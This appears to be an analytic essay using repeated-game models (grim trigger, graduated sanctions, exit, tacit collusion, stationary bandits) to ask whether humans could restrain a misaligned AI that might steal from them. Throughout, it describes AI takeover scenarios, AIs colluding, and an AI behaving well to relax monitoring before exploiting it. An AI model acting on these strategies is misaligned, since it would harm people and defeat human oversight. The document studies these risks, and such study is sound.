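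For the continuous test, patience must be high enough that δ^τ exceeds a threshold, where τ is the longest average time that a significant deviation takes to detect. This is the same effect as that of a delayed punishment. With payoffs of 37, 30 and 17, a 5% limit on false punishment and a detection time of five rounds, the threshold is

(37 − 0.95 × 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.425,

so a δ of 0.425^(1/5) ≈ 0.84 is sufficient, compared with 0.35 when players see everything at once. Demanding stronger evidence protects honest players but lengthens τ. Monitoring more players at once also calls for stronger evidence against each, because every additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

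False alarms also make it harder for humans to go through with a punishment. If deterrence works perfectly, the AI never steals, so every alarm is false and humans have reason to think so. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that an apparent defection was an accident. Let ε be the chance that an action turns out to be the opposite of what the player intended, and p the probability, before seeing the action, that the player meant to cooperate. The probability of an accident is

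εp/(εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.99, the probability that the defection was an accident is 0.0495/0.059 ≈ 0.84. A player who forgives when an accident is the more likely explanation will forgive whenever p is above 1 − ε = 0.95.

That rule is sensible for judging guilt but poor for deterrence. An AI that had earned enough trust could steal once and expect humans to assume it was an accident. To deter it, humans would have to punish at least some offences that were probably accidents, even though each punishment would also hurt the humans. They have reason to do so only if letting an offence pass would lead to more thefts.

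*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) is more favourable to leniency. Because monitoring an AI can take a lot of resources, the study simulates strategies that check on a partner less often once they trust it. These strategies promote cooperation when players make accidental errors at a moderate rate. But the simulated players all follow simple rules, whereas a patient AI could behave well to reduce the checks and then take advantage when it isn't being checked.

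### Penalties that grow with each offence

A milder alternative to permanent punishment, known as grim trigger, is to start with a small penalty and increase it after each offence. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed these graduated sanctions among the features of communities that manage shared resources well. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) contrasts them with grim trigger, noting that a small first penalty warns offenders and lets them correct a mistake without ending cooperation.

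Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adds graduated sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. Both players serve one year if they cooperate and two if they defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does. Harré adds a penalty of λk years to each defection, where k is the player's number of past defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk is above 1, cooperating is always better.

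With λ = 0.4, a player's first four defections carry penalties of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years. After these penalties, the first three defections save the player 1, 0.6 and 0.2 years, and the fourth would add 0.2. A player who plans ahead therefore does best by defecting three times, saving 1.8 years, and then cooperating forever, because the number of past defections matters only to a player who defects again. This schedule alone therefore doesn't support Harré's expectation that forward-looking agents, and AI systems especially, will avoid building up penalties even when the first ones are light. A high count would be a burden only if the player might later defect by accident, or if other players also retaliated.

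Harré suggests that the count could decline over time so that old mistakes eventually stop counting against a player. A patient AI could exploit this by offending, waiting for its count to fall and offending again. Making the first penalty large enough to remove all the gain could prevent this, but the system would no longer be lenient, which was its purpose. Graduated sanctions make sense where mistakes are common and a few early offences do little damage, as with an AI that sometimes exceeds its electricity quota. They do not protect against a first offence that leaves humans unable to impose a second penalty.

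Some current proposals for AI agents use the same idea. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for a knowledge base shared by many agents, starts with warnings, then limits an agent's rate of activity, then suspends the agent, and finally bans it. Some agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so they cannot learn from past penalties. A rate limit contains the harm such an agent does but does not deter the agent. The protocol also makes each agent's sanction status available, so that the agent or the company operating it can take that status into account.

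*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests raising penalties when the evidence is stronger and when offences are repeated. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, since an AI would face only a mild penalty on weak evidence.

### Who pays for the sanction?

Treating humanity as a single player hides another obstacle, which is that each country may leave the sanction to the others. Suppose that ten countries share the loss from a theft equally, so each loses 0.5. Any one of them could impose the sanction, at a cost of C = 2 to itself, and spare the other nine their losses. The group would be better off losing 2 than 5, but each country would rather lose 0.5 than 2, so none of them imposes the sanction.

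Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The first-order problem is getting people to cooperate, and the second is getting them to take on the burden of punishing those who don't. That burden may include more than the punishment itself. Harré counts monitoring, enforcement, coordination and keeping the rules up to date.

Repetition helps a single country less than it helps a united humanity. Return to C = 8, and suppose that one country knows that no other will act and that an unpunished theft will lead to theft for ever. If it punishes, it loses 8 now and then gets its share of the gains from trade, 0.3 per period. If it does nothing, it loses 0.5 in every period. Replacing H and B with these shares in the earlier condition gives

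δ_h ≥ (8 − 0.5)/(8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.90,

compared with 0.27 for humanity as a whole. With more countries, the threshold rises towards 1. Even a country patient enough to act alone would prefer another to do it.

An institution that all countries fund could solve the problem by penalising countries that refuse to pay as well as those that defect. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) gives two conditions for this to be stable: each member's share of the funding must be less than the penalty for cooperating without paying, and that share plus the cost of cooperating must be less than the penalty for defecting. If the ten countries split a cost of 2, each pays 0.2, so a penalty slightly above 0.2 would stop a cooperating country from withholding its share. However, members must keep paying the institution's running costs even when nobody defects.

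Penalties for exploiting cooperators may protect a coalition better than they start one. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) models a population in which some players always defect and others cooperate until their partner defects. With the paper's example payoffs, cooperation spreads only if more than a third of the population already cooperates. A penalty that removes half the payoff from exploiting a cooperator lowers this threshold to a fifth, and one that removes the whole payoff lowers it to a seventh. But the penalty does not apply when two defectors meet, so a population with no cooperators stays that way. A large enough penalty on known defectors in every encounter could change this.

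Monitoring costs raise a similar difficulty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country joins an agreement only if its gain from cooperation exceeds its share of those costs. Monitoring must therefore be intensive enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for every country to accept, and there may be no level that meets both conditions.

Some players may punish those who impose sanctions. *Who Saves us From Risk?* (2024) notes that in experiments, people who do not cooperate sometimes pay to punish those who do. A country that profited from an AI's thefts might likewise retaliate against those that sanctioned the AI, which would raise C for anyone considering sanctions.

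Another option is to make the AI or its operator bear the cost of punishing. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts and liability rules can still apply to the organisations that run AI agents, even when the agents ignore sanctions. A bond could also pay for enforcement. If the AI had posted a bond of 2 and the country that imposed the sanction could keep it, that country's cost would fall from 2 to 0. It would then do better by punishing than by losing 0.5, even if no other country helped. But a country that keeps the bond also profits from accusing an innocent AI, so someone else would have to decide whether a theft had occurred.

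## Can the option to leave restrain an AI that cannot be punished?

Fines and bonds work only if humans can collect or keep them. Thompson also considers an AI strong enough to evade or undo any punishment. In a single encounter, such an AI would always steal. But Thompson supposes that equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and that each can take what it likes from the people in its own area but nothing from its rivals. People can therefore respond to a theft by moving part of their zinc production into a rival's area.

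### The game with rival AIs

The game has no last round, and the AI moves first in each period. When it skims, it takes a share small enough that people still prefer staying to leaving. The payoffs below use the running example with C = 2.

| AI's move | Humans' reply | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Do nothing | E = 1 | B = 3 |
| Skim | Do nothing | K = 6 | −h = −2 |
| Skim | Sanction | K = 6 | −h − C = −4 |
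| Skim | Flee | 6 now, then L = 2 | −2 now, then −f = −3 |
| Steal | Do nothing | S = 10 | −H = −5 |
| Steal | Sanction | S = 10 | −H − C = −7 |
| Steal | Flee | 10 now, then L = 2 | −5 now, then −f = −3 |

Humans no longer recover the zinc when they impose a sanction, so C adds to what they have already lost. Since the sanction doesn't affect the AI either, they never impose one.

Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs S > K > L > E, and the humans' payoffs B > −h > −f > −h − C > −H. For humans, the results depend only on f lying between h and H. If f were below h, people would leave over ordinary skimming, and if it were above H, they would stay despite theft. The position of −h − C makes no difference, so setting C = 8 breaks Thompson's ranking without changing what either side does.

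### Why humans would leave

Thompson has humans play a grim trigger strategy in which one theft makes them leave for good. Humans who leave lose H in the period of the theft and f in every later period. Humans who stay and do nothing lose H in every period. Leaving is at least as good when

−H − δ_h f/(1 − δ_h) ≥ −H/(1 − δ_h).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ_h) gives

−H(1 − δ_h) − δ_h f ≥ −H,

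so δ_h H ≥ δ_h f, and therefore H ≥ f.

The discount factor does not change whether humans do better by leaving or staying. At δ_h = 0.5, leaving is worth −8 and staying −10. At δ_h = 0.2, leaving is worth −5.75 and staying −6.25. Humans have already lost the zinc when they decide, and leaving makes them better off in every later period. By contrast, humans needed some patience for a sanction that reduced their own payoff to be worthwhile.

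Leaving also avoids much of the free-rider problem, because a family or firm that moves away from a thief gets most of the benefit itself.

The value of f depends on how the rival behaves, which the model takes as given. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less, for example because it needs little zinc or is more benevolent. A rival just like the local AI is safe for newcomers only if it also has reason to skim instead of steal. If every AI would steal, f is at least as large as H and people gain nothing by moving.

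### When the AI prefers skimming

An AI that skims in every period gets K/(1 − δ). An AI that steals gets S once and L from then on, because people take their production with them. Skimming is at least as good when

K/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δL/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives K ≥ S − δ(S − L), so

δ ≥ (S − K)/(S − L) = 4/8 = 0.5.

Stealing earns the AI 4 points more than skimming now, but 4 points less in every later period. At δ = 0.8, skimming is worth 30 and stealing 18. At δ = 0.3, skimming is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9, so the AI steals. Thompson uses the same condition for humans who cannot leave, where L is low because people produce less after a theft.

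The threshold rises if fewer people can leave. If most of them are stuck, L might be 5 instead of 2, and δ would have to be at least 4/5 = 0.8. Once L reaches K, no amount of patience is enough to restrain the AI, because it gets as much by robbing those who remain as it got by skimming from everyone.

The threshold also assumes that people never come back. Thompson shows that leaving is better than staying to face more theft, but people who believed that the AI would only skim in future would prefer to return, since h is less than f. Suppose they return after n periods. Theft then costs the AI K − L = 4 in each of those n periods, so it is deterred when

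4(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 4.

If people return after two periods, δ must be at least 0.62 to deter the AI from stealing. If they return after one, no δ below 1 is enough. An AI that can win people back by promising to reform is therefore harder to deter. People's threat to stay away is credible if they expect the AI to steal again.

### A better refuge can make theft more likely

Thompson describes competition among the AIs as a "market for theft", in which they attract people by taking less. The refuge limits how much the local AI can skim. An AI that could choose any amount would raise h to f, the point at which people are about to leave. At f = 3 it could take somewhat more than in the running example.

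Now suppose a gentler rival lowers f to 1. The local AI must reduce its skim to keep people, and its payoff from skimming falls from 6 to, say, 4. The threshold for δ becomes (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. People lose less in each period of skimming, but the AI has less to lose by stealing. An AI with δ = 0.7 would have skimmed before the rival appeared, but now steals because its δ is below the threshold.

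A better refuge may also persuade more people to leave after a theft, which lowers L and therefore the threshold. But even if everyone left and L fell to 0, the threshold would be 6/10 = 0.6, still above the original 0.5.

Competition can therefore push the AI's take down only so far before it prefers theft. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest K that still restrains it:

K ≥ S − δ(S − L).

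With S = 10 and L = 2, an AI with δ = 0.7 must get at least 4.4 per period, and one with δ = 0.95 at least 2.4. This minimum falls towards L as the AI becomes more patient, but never below it. People choosing a refuge should therefore distrust an unusually good offer. If a rival with δ = 0.7 promised to take only 3 per period, it would do better to rob the newcomers once they had settled.

### Can competition lead to trade?

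Thompson concludes that the AI never trades, because it always does better by skimming or stealing. If humans put up with skimming, this is true whenever K is greater than E. But humans might leave after any taking, however small. The AI would then have no reason to skim, since it could take everything for the same penalty. It would trade if

E/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δL/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ (S − E)/(S − L).

In the running example this threshold is 9/8, which no discount factor can reach. An AI that robs people gets more than it would from trade, both in the first period (10 against 1) and in every later period (2 against 1). Thompson's conclusion therefore depends on L being greater than E.

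If everyone can leave, L is 0 and the threshold for δ is 0.9. At δ = 0.95, trading forever is worth 20 to the AI and stealing once is worth 10. Trading can still be the better choice for the AI if some people stay, as long as L is below E. At L = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.95.

The threat to leave over a small skim must also be credible. If people expected only more skimming, they would stay, because they would lose 2 per period by staying and 3 by leaving. But if they take the first skim as a sign that the AI will steal everything next, they expect to lose 5 in the next period by staying, so they leave. Stealing everything is also credible, because if the AI expects people to leave whatever it does next, its best move is to take everything first. Each side's behaviour makes the other's expectation correct, so trade is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when L = 0 and δ is at least 0.9.

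Skimming remains an equilibrium, and with L = 0 it requires only δ ≥ 0.4. A very patient AI might therefore settle into either pattern, depending on how people would react to a first skim. The trade equilibrium is weak because, after a first skim, both sides would do better to accept regular skimming, which leaves people with −2 instead of −3 and the AI with 6 instead of 0. If both sides know they would do this, the threat to leave does not deter the AI from skimming.

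E can also exceed L because trade is valuable. If E were 3 and L still 2, trade would be possible whenever δ is at least 7/8. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AIs to gain a great deal from trade, so on their view an AI could well earn more by dealing honestly with a whole population than by robbing those who stayed.

### What people need in order to leave

Economists have long studied the idea that people can discipline a ruler by moving. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) applied it to public services. A government cannot easily find out what to provide, because people have reason to understate how much they want a park or a police force if they hope that others will pay for it. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want when they choose a town. Parents might move to a town that spends heavily on schools, and others to one with a municipal golf course.

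Thompson uses the idea to explain what restrains an AI, whereas the towns in Tiebout's model don't have to change their behaviour to keep residents. Their taxes and services are fixed, and people sort themselves among them. Tiebout adds in a footnote that a city manager whose taxes are higher than those of similar towns will lose the job. Thompson's AI has no job to lose, so only the loss of output restrains it.

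Leaving could fail if any of Tiebout's assumptions does not hold. He assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumes that they live on dividends, so they need not find work where they settle, and that what one town does has no effect on its neighbours.

Several of these would be doubtful under rival AIs. People can move money and data easily, but not mines or farmland. They may not know how a distant AI treats its population, and a predatory AI would have reason to mislead them. Pollution or weapons from one area could also harm people in another, which would raise f towards H and make leaving pointless.

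A powerful AI might prevent people from leaving, as some human governments have. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its people were moving to the West. In Thompson's game, people always have a chance to flee after a theft, but an AI planning to steal could close the borders first.

Even with open borders, moving is expensive. Tiebout notes that higher moving costs make the outcome worse, and they also bring human patience back into the model. Suppose that people pay a single cost M when they leave. They save H − f = 2 in every later period, so leaving is worthwhile when

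δ_h(H − f)/(1 − δ_h) ≥ M,

or δ_h ≥ M/(M + H − f).

With M = 4, this is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. People with a lower discount factor stay and accept the thefts. A total theft might also leave them unable to pay M, which is a reason to keep some savings beyond the local AI's reach.

Moving costs also allow the AI to skim more. People who expect to lose h in every period will stay as long as

h ≤ f + M(1 − δ_h)/δ_h.

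At f = 3, M = 4 and δ_h = 0.8, the limit is 4 per period instead of 3.

These costs differ between people. Thompson's model has a single human player, so it cannot distinguish a software engineer who can leave tomorrow from a farmer who cannot. An AI that could tell them apart might treat the engineer well and take everything from the farmer. In the running example, L is above 0 because some people or assets stay behind, and the losses continue after the others are safe.

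### Collusion among rivals

People also gain little by moving if the AIs agree to take the same large share everywhere. The agreement need not be explicit. Firms sometimes keep prices high through what economists call tacit collusion, in which they don't communicate but each expects a price war if it undercuts the others.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive how patient the firms must be. Replace the firms with n AIs that together take π per period and share it equally. An AI that keeps to the agreement gets π/n in every period. If it takes slightly less from people than its rivals do, everyone moves to its area and it gets almost π once. The rivals then compete until none of them makes any profit. Collusion is stable when

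π/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ π,

or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The lowest δ at which AIs can sustain collusion is 0.5 for two AIs, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. This is a problem for Thompson's argument, because the patience that keeps an AI from stealing also helps it collude. With the numbers in the running example, the threshold for not stealing is also 0.5 when there are two AIs. If δ is 0.9, humans need at least eleven competing AIs to rule out collusion, and if δ is 0.99, they need more than a hundred.

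Two features of the AI game change these figures. First, people move between AIs more slowly than shoppers switch brands, which makes collusion easier to sustain. If an AI that undercuts its only rival has three quarters of the people in the first period instead of all of them, it gains less by breaking the agreement, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to (0.75 − 0.5)/0.75 ≈ 0.33. Second, competition cannot drive the AIs' takings to zero, because an AI left with too little would steal. This makes the price war a milder punishment, so collusion is harder to sustain.

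Differences in size between the AIs can help humans. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a market share of s colludes only if δ is at least 1 − s. An AI with a fifth of the population would need a δ of at least 0.8, since it has more people to win than a larger AI and a smaller share of the joint profit to lose. New entrants can also help, because they can attract people by taking less from them than the established AIs do. But a new AI would need computing power and territory, and its rivals might control both.

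Experiments with language models show that tacit collusion between AIs is a realistic concern. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices in repeated markets. Prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small changes in prompt wording greatly affected the size of the increase.

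In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents also kept prices high. Differences between agents generally weakened collusion, except for differences in model size. The larger model sometimes set a high price that the smaller one followed, so a mix of strong and weak AIs may not protect people.

Collusion can also become more stable when agents' instructions are refined over repeated play. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with such instructions held prices steadier than agents without them and kept colluding in new markets with different demand. All these agents were selling goods to customers who could refuse to buy, so the experiments show that AIs can coordinate, but not that they would coordinate to take from people.

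A single seller that refuses to take part can greatly weaken collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. The AIs play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may involve high prices. One seller then hands its pricing back to a human, who follows a simple rule that earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would have.

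If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the maximum, where N is the number of sellers. This limit is about 85% with two sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with a hundred. If five sellers switch, the limit is about 9%, whichever sellers they are.

The equivalent for people facing predatory AIs would be a refuge run by humans, or by an AI that ignored the agreement. The refuge would have to be strong enough to keep the other AIs out, and humans in Thompson's game are not that strong. The result also assumes that the other AIs keep to their original strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if the AIs can adapt to the particular seller that switched, prices can stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

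### AIs that change partners

Leaving punishes an AI only if it cannot easily replace the people who left. An AI that deals with people over the internet might cheat one group, take a new name and start again with another. In Thompson's notation, L then rises towards S, and the threat to leave loses its deterrent effect.

Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, use the term "serial defectors" for players who defect on one partner and then move on to another. They note that trading bots and other AI agents may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can. Grim trigger fails against serial defectors because the victim's threat to defect forever cannot affect a player who has already left.

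Their solution is to make the start of every relationship unrewarding. In their example, two players each get 4 if both defect, 5 from limited cooperation and 8 from full cooperation. A player who defects gets 11 against a partner offering limited cooperation and 14 against one offering full cooperation. The players are so patient that only their average payoff matters.

If partners cooperate fully from the first round, a serial defector gets 14 every time. If they begin with one round of mutual defection, it averages (4 + 14)/2 = 9, still more than the 8 from staying. Adding a round of limited cooperation brings the defector's average below 8, to (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5 if it leaves after the second round or (4 + 5 + 14)/3 ≈ 7.7 if it leaves after the third. Berker and Conitzer call the opening rounds a hazing period.

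The same approach can support trade with an AI. Suppose that people refuse to deal with any new AI for m periods and then trade with it. An AI that steals gets 10, waits m periods under its new name with a payoff of 0, and then trades again. Honest trade is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + δᵐ⁺¹/(1 − δ),

or δᵐ⁺¹ ≤ 10δ − 9.

The wait must be at least ten periods at δ = 0.99 and at least thirteen at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.9 it must be permanent, which is the earlier case of an AI that loses all its partners for good.

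Honest newcomers have to wait as well, and the people who turn them away lose trade, so each person has a reason to make an exception. If everyone else insists on the wait, an AI that cheats the one lenient partner still has to wait before it finds another, so that partner is fairly safe. But if everyone makes an exception, an AI can again gain by cheating one partner after another.

Humans and AIs also differ, whereas Berker and Conitzer's players are identical. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, extend the model to unequal players and find that the least wasteful hazing period sometimes falls mostly on one player. They also show that a player may want to restart without having cheated anyone, if the early rounds give it the highest payoffs. For instance, if people offered cheap computing power to attract new AIs, an AI could keep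 changing its name to collect it. Hazing cannot help when one player gains nothing from the cooperation that follows, so it would not restrain an AI that had no use for trade with humans.

People could instead share records of how each AI has behaved. But in *CoopEval* (2026), which tested language models, information about a partner's past behavior sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Records also help little if an AI can change its name.

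*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AIs are hard to identify even when they aren't trying to hide. They can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so a penalty may fall on an AI that did nothing wrong. The paper proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and any contract or payment would need its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any other AI might waste the assets or commit offences for which the A-corp would pay.

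An AI that abandoned its A-corp would leave those assets behind. Suppose it could find new partners at once and trade with them as before. It would then gain S − E = 9 by stealing and moving on, so assets worth more than 9 would deter it, however impatient it was. But the assets deter the AI only if humans can stop it from taking them along. An AI as strong as the one in Thompson's game could ignore the certificate and keep the computing power.

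## What happens when humans can neither punish nor leave?

Humans cannot credibly threaten to leave if they have nowhere to go. Rival AIs might collude, or one AI might be strong enough to control every refuge. Thompson still expects such an AI not to take everything, for a reason economists first developed to explain why many human rulers leave their subjects with something.

### Why a bandit might settle down

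*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. Warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, defeated the army of the bandit White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually while the bandits soon moved on.

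Olson explains that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he gets nothing from it later. People who expect such raids produce little. A stationary bandit holds his territory and keeps other thieves out. He collects more over the years by taking only part of what people make, because they then have a reason to make more. He also gains by keeping them alive and safe, and Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Olson calls the bandit's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

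### The game with one dominant AI

In Thompson's version, the AI trades, taxes or steals in each period. Taxing replaces skimming and means that the AI takes a share without giving anything in return, but leaves people enough to make producing worthwhile. Humans have no strategic choice, since they can't leave and a sanction would only add to their losses.

The AI's payoffs are the same as in the game with exit: 10 from theft (S), 6 from taxing (K), 2 in each period after a theft (L) and 1 from trade. The condition for restraint is therefore also the same, δ ≥ (S − K)/(S − L) = 0.5. L is low for a different reason, which is that people who have lost everything see little point in producing more, or the theft may have destroyed their ability to do so. The AI never trades, because taxing earns more in every period. After a theft, humans lose 5 in every later period, compared with 3 when they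 could flee.

The punishment here is lost output, and nobody has to organise it. A miner who expects to lose next year's zinc digs less of it, whatever other miners do, so there is no free-rider problem and people don't have to carry out a threat. However, the punishment lasts only as long as the distrust. If people went back to full production after two periods, the threshold would rise to 0.62, as it did when people fled and then returned.

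### How much the AI would take

Thompson treats the tax as a fixed amount. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, let the ruler choose it. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate their model. The ruler picks a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods, such as roads and courts, so as to maximise

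tY − G.

Output Y rises with G and falls with t. At the ruler's best choice,

Y + t(∂Y/∂t) = 0 and t(∂Y/∂G) = 1.

At the tax rate that meets the first condition, a slight increase would shrink output just enough to leave revenue unchanged. Under the second, the last unit spent on public goods raises tax revenue by exactly one unit.

In a numerical example without public goods, output is 100(1 − t) when people expect a tax rate of t. Revenue is then 100t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0.5. A model in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation* (Grossman and Noh, 1988) produces this pattern as a special case. People divide their time between work the ruler can tax and work he can't, such as growing food for themselves. Doing only untaxable work would be worth 50 to them on the same scale, and their total payoff at an expected tax rate of t is 50 + 50(1 − t)².

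| Expected tax rate | Taxable output | Revenue | Humans' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 18.75 | 78.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 18.75 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

At a tax rate of 0.5, humans are 37.5 worse off than with no tax. The AI gets 25 of that, and the other 12.5 is lost because humans stop doing work they no longer find worthwhile.

The AI could instead wait until people had produced 50 and then seize all of it. If they never produced anything taxable again, taxing would be at least as good when

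25/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

or δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 125 and seizure 50. At δ = 0.3, taxing is worth about 35.7, so the AI seizes everything.

That does not mean an AI with δ = 0.3 must be a plunderer. Suppose people expect a higher tax and produce less. The AI keeps to a rate of t when

tY/(1 − δ) ≥ Y,

and output cancels, leaving t ≥ 1 − δ. At a rate of 0.7, people produce 30 and the AI collects 21 per period. With δ = 0.3, that stream is worth 21/0.7 = 30, the same as seizing everything once. In Grossman and Noh's model, the ruler's discount factor is the probability of staying in power. An insecure ruler therefore charges more than the revenue-maximising rate and collects less, because nobody would believe a promise of lower taxes. This makes Thompson's division between patient taxers and impatient thieves less sharp. An impatient AI could also settle into taxing, but people would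 keep less.

A discount factor (δ) above 0.5 does not lower the tax either. An AI with δ = 0.9 could credibly promise to take only 10%, but it would then collect 9 per period instead of 25. Grossman and Noh's rulers sometimes charge less than the revenue-maximising rate because popularity helps them fend off political rivals, but a dominant AI has no rivals.

Democracies have another reason to tax less. In Olson's example, the revenue-maximising rate is one third, so the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat breaks even on that dollar. A majority that also earns a third of the country's market income loses another dollar in earnings, so it stops raising taxes sooner. An AI whose only income is taxes has no market earnings to lose, so it lacks this reason to tax less.

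The encompassing interest gives the AI a reason to help people produce. If it collects half of all output, it will spend 3 on a power line that raises output by 10, because it gets 5 back. It won't build the line if doing so costs 6, even though the line would still be worth building for society as a whole. The AI likewise has reason to keep a productive engineer healthy, but this interest gives it no reason to care for someone who will never produce anything it can tax.

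### Whether people could trust the AI's promises

Doubts about the AI reduce its revenue. If it taxes at 0.5 but people think there is a 20% chance that it will take everything, they expect a rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. They therefore produce 40 instead of 50, and the AI collects 20 instead of 25. It would gain 5 per period by removing the doubt. Thompson suggests that even a misaligned AI might therefore commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or a fair procedure to follow before it takes anything.

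It is difficult to find a commitment that a dominant AI can't undo. Olson points out that an autocrat can overrule any judge, so no court can hold him to a promise, and his subjects never fully believe him. A dominant AI could likewise abolish any cap it set on what it takes from people. The value of future revenue would restrain it, but people can't observe how much weight the AI gives to that revenue.

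Humans would have reason to worry, because Olson's ruler behaves very differently when his horizon is short. If he cares only about the coming year, he will seize a factory worth 100 rather than collect 10 in tax from it. If he does not care about the future at all, he behaves like a roving bandit again. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't age, but that claim needs separate examination.

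### Human autocrats as evidence

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a stationary bandit is much better than a roving one. Olson's argument largely assumes that the ruler behaves like a profit-maximising firm, and Cowen offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

Olson writes that Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output for their own purposes than any earlier regime had, which helped make the Soviet Union a superpower. That fits a ruler who maximises what he can extract, but it also shows that an encompassing interest may do little for the people who live under it. Olson attributes most of the harm autocrats do to society to their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which has no natural limit, rather than to their personal luxuries.

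An AI that wanted only paperclips might resemble Olson's ruler more closely than Mao did. But it might also want to make sure that humans could never threaten it, and so it could accept a revenue of 10 from a scattered, uneducated population rather than 25 from a prosperous one. The model does not rule this out, because it measures the AI's payoff by the resources it collects.

Thompson's more hopeful conclusion, that catastrophe is avoidable even under a dominant AI, also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In the tax example, people survive and keep 62.5% of what they would have had, but they have no say in how the AI governs them and cannot remove it. Many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe, particularly if it never ended.

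According to Olson, oppressed populations seldom overthrow a determined autocrat, because each person would bear the full risk of rebelling and get a tiny share of the benefit. Autocrats more often fall for other reasons, such as a succession crisis. Democracy tends to emerge when no leader is strong enough to subdue the others, as in England after its civil wars. An AI that doesn't die and has no equals would face neither a succession crisis nor rivals strong enough to resist it.

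### An AI with only one chance to take

In the second model, no AI has an encompassing interest, because there are many powerful AIs and none can count on controlling a population for long. Each has one chance to take from people who can neither punish it nor escape. The AIs are in the position of Olson's roving bandits, and humans seem to have no protection.

Thompson's answer comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for European exporters on the coast. They controlled the supply of firearms and could often overpower the villages they visited. The villagers rarely travelled far, so a caravan could rob them and disappear. Refusing to deal with it afterwards would have been pointless, since it could return and rob them again.

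Villagers could still choose how much to have on hand. If they kept large stocks, they invited a raid. If they kept only what they needed to live, a raid was not worth the journey, but they also had little to trade. Credit solved this problem. A caravan paid in advance, and villagers then tapped the rubber or hunted the elephants. Until they did, the goods were still in the forest, where the caravan could not easily steal them. Caravans usually paid in goods that people used up quickly, such as alcohol, tobacco or cloth, so the traders could not take the payment back later.

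Leeson draws on the reports of about twenty European travellers. One of them, the trader Henrique Augusto Dias de Carvalho, called such credit indispensable. Leeson also finds that references to it were rare in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major part of the trade, and common in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This pattern supports his account, because a village could leave rubber in the forest but could not keep its own people out of slavers' reach.

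In Thompson's version, humans first decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only enough to live on. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. The AI's payoff from trade, E, is 4 instead of 1, and its payoff from ignoring humans, I, is 3. If humans produce no surplus, its payoff from stealing is 1.

| Humans produce | AI steals | AI ignores them | AI trades |
|---|---|---|---|
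| A surplus | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Only enough to live on | 1 | 3 | 4δ, after paying in advance |

If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, stealing is its worst option, and it pays in advance when 4δ ≥ 3, or

δ ≥ I/E = 0.75.

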